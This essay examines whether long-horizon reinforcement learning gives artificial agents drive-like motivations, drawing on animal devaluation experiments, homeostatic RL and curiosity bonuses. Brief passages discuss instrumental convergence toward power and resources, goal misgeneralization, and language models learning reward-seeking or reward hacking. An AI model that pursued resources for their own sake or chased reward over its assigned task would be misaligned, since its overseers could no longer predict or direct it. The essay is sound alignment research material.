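# Whether long-horizon reinforcement learning produces drive-like persistent motivations

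## What would count as a drive in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains artificial agents, such as game-playing programs, robots and chatbots, by making actions that lead to higher reward more likely. Animals also learn from reward, but bodily needs drive them to seek it. A rat looks for food because its body is short of energy, and it keeps looking even in a strange cage, taking paths it has never used and putting off whatever else it was doing. Researchers disagree about whether RL on long tasks can give an artificial agent a motivation of that kind, one that outlasts the task that produced it. The question is hard to settle largely because such a motivation is hard to recognize.

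Suppose trainers reward a simulated delivery vehicle for reaching a distant depot, which it can't reach without refueling. After long training, it reliably stops at pumps and fills up, but it also keeps collecting fuel when its tank is full and its last trip is over.

Planning, habit or a drive could explain this, and an observer who watches only the pumps can't tell which. The agent may plan for another trip, for which a reserve would help. Gathering fuel is then instrumental behaviour, which means seeking something only because it helps to reach another goal. Or the agent may stop out of habit, because the sight of a pump triggers the stop, as it did thousands of times in training, whatever the stop now brings. Or it may have something like a drive and seek fuel for its own sake.

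Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that this ambiguity is general, because RL strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour, and quite different motivations can lead to the same behaviour. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the difference may become visible only after training, in situations where those motivations favour different actions. An experimenter therefore has to change the situation to tell the motivations apart.

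### What reward does to an agent

The standard textbook describes RL as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This mapping is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network that takes the agent's observations as input and outputs an action. Training is divided into episodes, each a single attempt from start to reset. An episode for the vehicle might begin at a warehouse with a little fuel in the tank and end when the vehicle reaches the depot or runs out of fuel. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that preceded high reward become more likely in similar situations.

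Later rewards usually count for less. The algorithm multiplies a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and so trains the policy towards a high value of the sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The horizon is how far ahead rewards still influence what the agent learns. A common rule of thumb puts it at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the horizon is 10 steps, and a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.00003 of its value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the horizon is 100 steps, and the same reward keeps about 0.37. Under the shorter horizon, a fuel stop that pays off 100 steps later gets next to no reinforcement. Task length matters because longer horizons let training reinforce the pursuit of fuel, money and other general-purpose means.

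The episode's end matters too. If every episode stops at the depot, the agent never experiences fuel that is plentiful and useless. A policy that fills up for the trip and a policy that fills up whenever it can will earn much the same reward, provided the extra stops cost little, and training has no grounds for preferring one to the other. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the point with colour: if the goal is the only red object around, selecting agents for reaching the goal also selects them for reaching red things. (When an agent then competently pursues the wrong one of the two in a new situation, researchers speak of goal misgeneralization.)

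Turner's essay mainly argues against the simple answer that the agent wants reward. In the policy-gradient methods he discusses, which adjust the policy directly without building a model of the world, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to compute an update. The policy need not receive that number as an input, and it runs just as well after the trainers have switched the reward off. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the computations that got the trash into the can, and those computations concern trash. The presses don't strengthen computations about the button, because those played no part in the earlier successes.

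On this view, a trained agent can seek reward but need not. In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner concedes that language models complicate his account, because they learn about reward from text before RL begins, and RL could then reinforce a tendency to seek it. Even agents that plan, choosing actions by their predicted results, need not seek reward. Byrnes points out in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that such a planner cannot consult the true reward function in advance. It acts on a learned estimate of what is rewarding, and that estimate can assign high value to food or friendship as well as to reward itself. The reward function therefore does not settle what a trained agent seeks, so finding out requires testing the agent.

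### Need, drive and drive-like motivation

The vocabulary for such tests comes from the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 theory of motivation. An animal's body keeps regulated variables, such as energy or temperature, near preferred levels called set points. A need is the gap between a variable and its set point, and a drive is an internal state that grows with the need and pushes behaviour towards reducing it. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) applies these definitions to artificial agents, with a function that measures the gap and a reward for shrinking it.

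Under their definition, food taken at or beyond the set point brings negative reward. An agent with a set point for fuel should therefore stop at a full tank, so the delivery vehicle's behavior is closer to hoarding than to hunger. A broader term is useful because it can cover both hunger and an appetite that no amount of fuel reduces. Here, a drive-like motivation is a lasting tendency to seek something for its own sake, by flexible means and across tasks, whether or not doing so serves the current task.

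Hull also believed that all needs feed one general drive, so that thirst could stand in for hunger. Burton and Balleine (2022) report in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that early experiments partly supported him. Water deprivation, and even mild foot shocks, could maintain responses that rats had learned when short of food, but only within limits. On this evidence, an agent that merely becomes more active when anything runs low has not shown a drive for fuel.

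None of these terms implies feeling. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to mean a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result. They use it as a model for predicting what a system will do, and the word has only that meaning here.

### Making the food worthless

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions using outcome devaluation experiments, which Bouton (2021) reviews in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without requiring it to press the lever, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill and puts it off the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they still like the pellets. Finally, both groups can press the lever again, but it no longer delivers anything.

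Withholding the food is essential because the rats made averse to the pellets could otherwise learn from each new press that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, they can rely only on what they learned earlier. If a rat presses less than the controls, it must have connected the press with the pellet and the pellet with its current value, and psychologists call its pressing goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, even though it would refuse the food if offered, it is pressing out of habit.

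*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a gentler variant. Before a test without reward, the mice had 45 minutes with the flavoured drink they had been earning or, on another day, with a different flavour. After limited training, they pressed less when they had drunk their fill of the earned flavour than when they had drunk the other one.

In rats, long practice does not always turn an action into a habit. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses are enough to form a habit in one common set-up. In another, where a 30-second tone signalled that pressing could earn a pellet, rats were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054. Predictability mattered more than the number of presses. Rats that could earn a pellet during every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn one during only half the tones did not, even though the experimenters had matched the number of rewarded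 presses. Bouton's explanation is that attention to an action fades once its reward is certain. Whether neural networks behave similarly is a separate question, but a long training run clearly does not establish that an agent acts from habit.

A single failed devaluation test does not show that a behavior is an overtrained habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that ignored devaluation after two or eight training sessions, responded to it after sixteen, and ignored it again after thirty-one.

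The results are also harder to interpret for the vehicle than for the rat. The experimenter spoils the rat's food itself, but ending the vehicle's trips only removes the agent's use for fuel. If the agent keeps gathering fuel, it may be acting out of habit, or it may now seek fuel for its own sake, and devaluation alone cannot show which.

An experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli (2025) discusses in *On the origin of the reward function*, shows a way round this. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water repellent with lithium chloride. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that only turned on the cue, and the rats pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue, at first only a sign of food, had become something the rats sought as an end. The result is persuasive because the sugar water had lost its value and the rats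 could not have been pressing the lever from old habit, since the earlier phases had no lever.

### Five tests

The same logic extends to five tests, and hunger serves as the standard for each.

The experimenter first makes the resource useless to the agent and ensures that the agent can detect the change. For the vehicle, this means that there are no more trips and that fuel brings no other benefit. A vehicle that has always had another trip, and has no sign that this one was the last, may just be keeping a sensible reserve. Hunger easily passes this test, because a hungry animal eats even when eating brings it no other benefit.

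The next test is whether the agent tries a new route when its usual pump stops working and fuel is available elsewhere through different actions. An agent acting from habit would go back to the broken pump, whereas one with a drive would try other ways to get fuel, as a hungry animal does when it can't get food the usual way.

A change in deprivation may not affect an animal's behavior until it has experienced the reward in its new state. Rigoli describes a study in which rats learned to press for food while hungry. The experimenter then fed one group to satiety, and in a test without food both groups pressed equally often. When presses produced food again, the sated rats stopped after a few trials, apparently because they had to taste the food while sated before its lower value could affect what they did. Burton and Balleine report the same pattern across many such experiments, but add that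 habits respond directly to a change in motivational state. An experimenter who alters the vehicle's fuel level should therefore let it take on some fuel at the new level before measuring anything, and should not treat a response to the level as proof of a drive. Even hunger takes some learning. Burton and Balleine cite work in which rat pups deprived of food did not look for it unless they had earlier eaten while deprived.

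The new-task test moves the agent to a task that doesn't involve fuel. Habits tend to weaken outside the place where they formed, and Bouton found this even when only the test chamber changed. Hunger, by contrast, stays with an animal when it moves. The new task has to differ enough from the old one, or a habit will carry over because the tasks are similar.

The last test is whether the agent has an internal state that, when altered, changes the behaviour. For hunger, the best-known candidate is the activity of AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that become more active when an animal goes without food. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, used light to stimulate these cells for an hour in well-fed mice with no food present. When they turned the light off and brought food in, the mice ate nearly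 as much as mice that had fasted overnight. In a test where mice had to press a lever for food, and each pellet required more presses than the last, stimulated mice pressed the working lever 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times. The same internal change thus led mice to eat when food was freely available and to work for it when it was not.

The state behind a drive doesn't have to track the underlying need from moment to moment. AgRP neurons become less active within seconds of an animal seeing or smelling food, before it has eaten, yet their effect on appetite lasts for tens of minutes. Removing a state can also have less consistent effects than adding it. Destroying these neurons in adult mice reduces eating in some experiments but not others, according to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*.

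For the vehicle, the three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | Hunger | Vehicle that plans | Vehicle with a habit | Vehicle with a drive-like motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness removed | Animal eats though eating earns nothing else | Stops once it can detect the change | Continues at familiar pumps | Continues |
| New route | Animal tries another way to food | Uses the new source if a trip requires it | Returns to the dead pump | Uses the new source even with no trip ahead |
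| Deprivation varied | Animal eats and works more when deprived | Gathers what the trip requires | Changes little, unless the fuel gauge helps to trigger the stop | Gathers more when low if fuel is regulated; gathers at any level if it hoards |
| New task | Hunger carries over | Gathers only if the new task needs fuel | Weakens or disappears | Gathers anyway |
| Internal state located | Stimulating AgRP neurons makes fed mice eat | Altering the predicted trip changes gathering | Altering the recognition of pumps changes gathering | Altering a fuel-related state changes gathering across tasks |

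No single criterion is enough. A habit can persist after it stops being useful, and a planner will find new routes to fuel as long as it needs fuel for a trip. The case for a drive-like motivation becomes strong when the same agent keeps seeking fuel after fuel has become useless, uses a route it did not practise, and does this again in an unrelated task. If the seeking also varies with the fuel level, and an internal state can increase or decrease it, the comparison with hunger is fair.

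### Four views

Yoshida and colleagues represent the view that drives come from regulated needs built into the agent, though they do not claim this is the only way drives can arise. Turner's account of reward points towards a second view, that training turns things that merely led to reward into things the agent seeks for their own sake. A third follows from the theory of instrumental convergence, according to which power and resources help with almost any long-term goal. On this view, agents seek resources because they are useful, and should stop when they are not. The fourth view traces the survival-like behaviour of language models to the human text they learned to imitate before RL began. Mallen and Shlegeris lend it some support when they say that this earlier training still shapes much of what current models do, and Turner suggests in a later essay that models may pick up from text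 the stereotype of an AI that chases reward.

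## The case that drives need a regulated internal state

A rat stops working for food when it is full and starts again hours later because the state of its body has changed, even if its cage and training stay the same. Researchers who think designers must build drives into artificial agents start from this observation. They expect an agent's motivation to rise and fall in the same way only if something inside the agent runs down and it earns reward for restoring it.

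Researchers have developed this idea in a branch of RL called homeostatic RL, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within narrow limits. It uses ordinary learning algorithms, but the reward depends on the agent's internal state. A designer would normally attach a fixed reward to an event, such as ten points for reaching a depot. In homeostatic RL, the reward for a meal depends on how hungry the agent is when it eats, and it can be large, zero or negative.

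### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out the version that later papers build on. At time $t$ the body's $N$ regulated variables have the values $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, and their set points are $H^* = (h_1^*, \dots, h_N^*)$. The drive function measures the distance between the two:

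$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

To compute the drive, take each variable's gap from its set point, raise it to the power $n$, add up the results and take the $m$-th root. The modeller chooses $n$ and $m$. An action has an outcome $K_t$, which is the amount it adds to each variable, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

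Suppose an agent has only one need, energy, and the modeller sets $n = 4$ and $m = 3$. The drive is then the energy deficit raised to the power 4/3, and the same 10 units of food can earn quite different rewards:

| Energy deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 136.8 | 93.2 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 0 | 21.5 |
| 0 (at the set point) | 0 | 21.5 | −21.5 |

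In the last row the meal pushes energy 10 units too high, and the formula treats a surplus like a shortage. For the same reason, an agent 10 units short gets zero reward from 20 units of food and a reward of about −32.7 from 30 units. Keramati and Gutkin offer this effect of large portions as a testable prediction, because older models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's deprivation, so a bigger meal was always more rewarding.

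Deprivation raises reward because the drive curve gets steeper as the deficit grows. With one need and a deficit of $x$, the drive is $x^{n/m}$ and its slope is $(n/m)\,x^{n/m-1}$. If $n$ is larger than $m$, the slope increases with $x$, and each unit of food removes more drive from a hungrier agent. If the exponents are equal, the slope is constant, and 10 units of food earn a reward of 10 whether the deficit is 40 or 10. So a set point alone doesn't make food more rewarding to a hungry agent. Keramati and Gutkin get that effect by requiring $n > m > 1$, and they justify the choice with experiments in which hungrier rats worked harder for food before giving up.

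The same curve makes the agent avoid risk. At a deficit of 40, a guaranteed meal of 10 units gives a reward of 43.6, while a coin toss between no food and 20 units gives 41.3 on average, because the second 10 units reduce drive less than the first. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with a simulated agent that could stay in either of two compartments. Both supplied the same average amount of food, enough to replace what the agent used up, but one supply varied more. The agent learned to prefer the steadier one.

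When an agent has several needs, one unmet need can reduce the reward for meeting another. If the agent in the example is also 40 units short of water, the reward for 10 units of food falls from 43.6 to about 22.4. Because the formula takes a root of the total, the same reduction in hunger lowers the overall drive by less when the total is larger. In Hull's theory, thirst could substitute for hunger, but here it lowers the value of food. This fits experiments that Keramati and Gutkin cite, such as those in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour.

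### Why the best policy keeps the body stable

An agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided it discounts the future. Keramati and Gutkin prove this in a few lines. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$. The sum of discounted rewards (SDR) is

$$\text{SDR} = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

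Each later drive value appears twice. The reward for arriving at $D_1$ subtracts it at full weight, and the next reward adds it back at the smaller weight $\gamma$. What remains of it is $-(1-\gamma)D_1$, and the same happens to $D_2$, $D_3$ and so on. Collecting the terms gives

$$\text{SDR} = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,\text{SDD}$$

where SDD is the discounted sum of the drives the agent passes through, $D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots$, on its way to the set point. The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, and $1-\gamma$ is positive, so the course of action with the highest reward is also the one with the smallest total deviation.

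Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the SDD term vanishes and total reward depends only on the agent's starting and final states. The agent with a deficit of 40 could restore its energy in one step, or let the deficit grow to 80 and restore all of it in the next step. Both courses earn 136.8 without discounting, although the detour might kill an animal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct course still earns 136.8, but the detour earns only about 102.3. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is a reason for animals to discount rewards.

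In simulations, agents stayed within bounds under looser conditions than the proof requires. One agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from it. Keramati and Gutkin explain that a learner moving at random seldom goes far in one direction before it turns back, and by then it has learned that each step outward reduces its reward. The agents also stayed within bounds when the discount factor was 1.

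The algebra doesn't depend on biology, however. $D$ could measure the delivery vehicle's distance from its depot, and the proof would still hold. It shows that the best policy keeps $D$ small, whatever quantity the designer chooses for it, but gives no reason why that quantity should be a bodily need.

The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues connects the drive-reduction reward with reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The drive-reduction reward can be split into a penalty for being away from the set point, $-(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$, and a shaping term, $D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}$. This may help explain an earlier result. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several ways of defining the reward and found that the difference in drive worked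 best.

### Acting before the need arises

Hull's original theory could not explain why animals eat before they are short of energy, or warm up before they are cold. Keramati and Gutkin show that a learning agent with a drive will act before a need arises if it can predict the need.

The argument starts from an experiment with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Each day, rats received an ethanol injection after the same cue. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared.

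In the simulation, an agent saw the cue and either started a warming response or did nothing. A forced drop in temperature followed an hour later. The reward for each choice was the discounted fall in drive over the next 24 hours, and the agent gradually learned to start warming at the cue. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate the idea in their review with a bell that announces cold. The simulated animal learns to shiver when the bell rings, while its temperature is still at the set point, and doesn't shiver without the bell.

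Shivering at the bell reduces reward at first, because it pushes the temperature away from the set point, and increases reward only when the cold arrives. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would therefore never learn to do it. A longer horizon changes behaviour here by letting the agent serve its existing drive earlier. The learned response can also occur when there is no temperature drop to counter. In the first trial without ethanol, the simulated agent warms itself past its set point, as the rats did. The drive explains how the agent learned the response, but by then the cue alone is enough to trigger it.

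Agents can also misjudge what will meet a need. Food delivered into a vein reduces an animal's deficit but usually doesn't reward it. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered into the stomach. The model therefore computes reward from the expected effect of food or water, which the animal judges by taste and smell. The actual effect determines when the animal has had enough. In this model, saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy, is rewarding because the animal overestimates how much it will reduce the deficit.

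A similar addition produces overeating. Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus $T$ for very tasty food to a reward that otherwise equals the fall in drive. They show that when drive is the squared deficit, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$, where $K$ is the nutritional content of a portion. Simulated agents that started 50 units below the set point settled at it on normal food and above it on tasty food.

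By this result, a vehicle with a regulated need for fuel and an added bonus for fuel itself would overfill its tank but eventually stop, because the penalty for each extra unit grows with the surplus. The bonus therefore doesn't explain a vehicle that keeps collecting fuel endlessly.

A steady level also doesn't prove that an agent has a set point. Some physiologists argue that body weight stays stable because opposing influences happen to balance, and that nothing in the body represents a target. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, since any such balance can be described by a drive function. This equivalence is convenient for theorists, but it makes it harder for experimenters to tell whether an agent has a set point. A vehicle that keeps its tank half full may have a set point for fuel, or it may just be trading off the downside of stopping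 against the risk of running out.

### Simulated bodies that run down

In Keramati and Gutkin's basic model, the internal state stays constant when the agent does nothing, unlike the state of a real body. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. They gave their agent a body that changes continuously, extended the proof to continuous time and let the agent learn by trial and error how its body worked. They supplied the drive function at the start, so the agent did not have to learn what to want.

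The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep in a square arena with food sources at fixed places. After training, the researchers gave it one need at a time and mapped how much future deviation it expected at each location. It expected less deviation near the food that would meet its current need, so it had learned which places were good for it in each state.

*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, a 2024 follow-up by Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, tested an agent with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent began with little of either, and its levels fell below zero while it explored. It was beginning to reach the first set point by 6,000 iterations and approaching the second by 8,000. By 14,000, it walked directly to the supplies when it ran low. The agent also rested, but the researchers had imposed this separately. It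 couldn't run above one threshold of muscular fatigue or walk above another, and with too little sleep it could only sleep. Fatigue did not count towards the drive in this version, so the resting is weak evidence of a motive to rest.

Other groups have put homeostatic reward into deep RL, in which a large neural network learns directly from raw observations. Yoshida (2018) trained agents that learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilize their essential variables, all from one reward derived from a theory of survival. *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), by Yoshida and others, extended this approach to the control of individual joints. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, simulated bodies learned to move as a by-product of regulating their internal states, because they had to move to obtain food.

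The most detailed experiment is about diet. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, simulated a four-legged animal with eight joints in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. Each colour supplied one of two nutrients. In the simplest version, both nutrient levels fell by 0.00015 every 0.05-second step, and eating a ball added 0.1 to the matching level, enough to offset about 33 seconds of decline. The animal died if either level went more than 1 above or below its set point, so without food it would last between five and six minutes.

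The network received 27 readings of the body's posture and movement, 40 of the distance to food and two of the nutrient levels. It was rewarded for reducing the squared distance between the nutrient levels and their set point, with small penalties for poor posture and effort. The reward had no separate term for walking or touching a ball.

The researchers then used a test from nutritional biology. An animal whose only food has the wrong mix of two nutrients must eat too much of one, too little of the other, or a bit of both, and species differ in the compromise they make. Three versions of the simulated body, all trained with the same reward formula, reproduced three patterns known from locusts.

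The versions differed only in metabolism. In the simplest version, the two nutrients ran down independently, and the animal ate whichever one it lacked. In the second, a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, and the animal ate only when it was short of both. In the third, the body held one nutrient constant, and the animal regulated only the other.

Weighting the drives differently also changed the pattern. As the blue nutrient's weight rose from equal to the red's to 16 times as much, the animals tolerated larger errors in red. Some of these averages cover only the animals that survived the test, so they may overstate how well the animals coped with a poor diet.

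All these agents learned from one combined reward. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) instead gave each need its own learner. Yoshida and colleagues report that these learners compete over which action to take, and that this was more efficient in complex environments. Laurencon and colleagues describe the approach as divide and conquer, with each learner learning its own policy from its part of the reward.

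In the combined formula, thirst lowers the reward for food. Giving the hunger learner its own reward removes this effect, so hunger and thirst can conflict only when the agent chooses an action. The work suggests that an agent can balance several needs without a single overall drive, though each learner still depends on a need that the designers specified.

### Whether a drive requires a vulnerable body

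Some researchers argue that the agent must have a body that can fail, not just a regulated number. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed a class of robots built around homeostasis. According to Laurencon and colleagues, these robots would derive their emotions directly from their internal states and learn from a wide and unfamiliar environment while monitoring their own condition.

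*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a paper on cooperation between agents, describes homeostatic RL as based on the premise that the agent has a vulnerable body. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), also on cooperation, shares this premise and adds that the regulated variables are not arbitrary, because the agent depends on them to stay viable.

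The best reason to require a regulated internal state is that the need to regulate it persists across tasks. A delivery task ends when the parcel arrives, but the agent's body keeps running down during the next one. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) similarly contrasts regulation with curiosity, arguing that internal variables the agent must keep within bounds still constrain its behaviour when there is nothing new to explore. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* also proposes homeostasis as an open-ended objective.

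Death affects the agent's total reward under the drive-reduction formula because the agent can never earn back what it lost on the way to its fatal deficit. If the episode ends at death and no reward can follow, the total is the same as if the agent had stayed at that deficit forever. A plain penalty for every step away from the set point would work less well, because an agent with little chance of recovery could improve its total by dying sooner and ending the penalties.

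But the experiments don't show that a body has to be able to die for an agent to learn to regulate it. The 2024 agent of Laurencon and colleagues couldn't die and kept exploring even when either resource fell below zero, yet it still learned to keep both near their set points. In this case, regulation needed only a level that kept drifting from its set point and a reward for restoring it.

Researchers who favour homeostatic RL have extended it beyond the body. The review by Yoshida and colleagues cites Juechems and Summerfield's suggestion that people set internal financial goals that work like set points. If a bank balance can be a regulated variable, a software agent's stock of computing time could be one too. Those who think drives need a vulnerable body could reply that a person abandons a savings target more easily than hunger, and that a motive needs real stakes to last. No one in this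 line of work has tested that claim about persistence by training otherwise identical agents with and without the possibility of death and then moving them to a new task.

In a simulation, the designer also chooses how the animal is vulnerable. The nutrition study removed one of the animal's needs by holding a nutrient constant, and a designer could make the animal immortal by deleting the rule that ends the episode. Real robots have batteries and motors that wear out, so they can fail whatever their software contains. But a robot seeks its charger only if its training or its program has connected a low battery with that behaviour.

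### What these experiments say about the origin of drives

Of the five tests, homeostatic agents do best on the one that varies deprivation. The animals in the nutrition study chose food according to what they lacked. They also kept foraging in test sessions where the researchers no longer updated the network, which fits Turner's point that a trained policy runs without reward.

In these diet tests, the researchers gave balls of every colour the same mix of nutrients. When that mix was mostly red nutrient, the animals made unexpectedly large errors. The researchers suggest this was because animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do, while their surplus of red grew. A rat can learn by eating that a food no longer meets its need, but the animals' network was frozen, so they could not. Their need flexibly determined what they looked for, but their way of meeting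 it was closer to a habit.

Passing the internal-state test is less informative for a network than for a rat. Neuroscientists had to find the cells that produce hunger, whereas in the nutrition study the designers gave the network its two nutrient levels as inputs. The network had no memory to infer them from, so without those inputs it could not have distinguished hunger from fullness. (Whether networks build such signals when nobody supplies them is a separate question.) Yoshida (2025) also notes that because reward is computed from the internal readings, an agent that observes those readings over time implicitly receives information about its reward.

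Most of these studies have not tried a new task. The diet changed, but the animal stayed in the arena where it had learned to forage, and it still needed the same two nutrients. An agent that kept its internal readings and reward formula in a different task might well keep looking for food. That would show that its designers had built the need into the agent rather than into the first task.

Being built in doesn't make these drives fake. A rat doesn't invent its need for food, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution may have set the parameters of the drive function, including the set points. But the experiments can't settle where drives come from, because the designers chose the regulated variable, gave it a set point, penalized deviations from it and in most cases let the policy observe the gap. RL then found movements, routes and food choices that served the drive the designers had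 supplied.

One finding supports the stronger claim that regulation has to be in the reward. Laurencon and colleagues report that when Yoshida's group tried a simple reward for capturing food, the agents did not become homeostatic. That makes sense, because an agent that gets the same reward for every meal has no reason to stop when it is full. But such an agent may still want food all the time. The result shows that rewarding an agent for getting a resource is different from rewarding it for keeping that resource at a certain level. It leaves open whether training can produce an appetite without a set point.

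Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system, and they list social rewards and novelty among those it doesn't yet cover. In their model, cues that predict food, such as a light, can also acquire value through learning, so an agent can come to seek something that meets no need directly. To find out whether RL can create a drive, an experimenter would have to give an agent a resource that runs down, reward it only for something else, and see whether it keeps regulating or collecting the resource once the other goal is gone.

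## Curiosity and empowerment as drives built into the reward

Rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new space, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, though neither behaviour meets a bodily need. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review such findings in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* and explain why most psychologists stopped treating curiosity as a by-product of hunger or thirst. If an animal values something only because it predicts food, it loses interest when the food stops coming, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal without any food.

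Designers can give an artificial agent a similar motive through an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own learning or available options rather than from the task. At each step the agent receives $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the task reward and $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward does not require an internal quantity with a set point. Yoshida and colleagues regard it as a complement to homeostatic reward, since curiosity can help a hungry agent find food.

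### Rewarding surprise

The oldest recipe, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991, rewards an agent for failing to predict what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used a version with two networks. One network, $\phi$, turns each observation $x$ into a shorter list of numbers called features. The other, $f$, predicts the next features from the current observation and the action $a$. The bonus is the squared error:

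$$i_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the delivery vehicle turns into an unfamiliar street. The network predicts the features (0.2, 0.9), but the actual features are (0.8, 0.1). The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.64, so the bonus, which is their sum, is 1. After many visits the network predicts (0.75, 0.15), so the bonus drops to 0.005 and the vehicle can earn more elsewhere.

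Burda and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game scores only for evaluation. Agents with one type of learned features outscored an agent that acted at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew long enough to break the emulator.

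In a few games, the curious agents scored worse than random play. The researchers suspect that curiosity works in most of the others because designers build games so that progress reveals new things. The results may therefore depend as much on how the games were designed as on the curiosity bonus.

Some agents also learned to avoid dying, although nobody rewarded them for staying alive. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of an episode because it can give away the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without that signal, death only returned the agent to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. Returning there earned little curiosity reward, so the agent learned to stay alive and reach less familiar parts of the game. This behaviour is instrumental, and the same agent would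 presumably seek death if it led somewhere new.

Rewarding prediction error fails when the agent encounters random noise. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, the best possible prediction is 0.5. That prediction is always off by 0.5, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus of 0.25, the squared error, for as long as it watches. Burda and colleagues tested the effect of noise in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Agents that earned only this reward never found it, while those that also earned a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

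### Random network distillation

A second paper of the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changes what the agent has to predict. A target network with fixed random weights, $g$, turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network, $\hat{g}$, learns to reproduce that list from the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the predictor's error:

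$$i_t = \lVert \hat{g}(x_{t+1}) - g(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The coin-toss screen now stops producing reward. The agent still can't predict whether 0 or 1 will come next, but the target network always gives the same output for the same picture, and the predictor soon learns both outputs.

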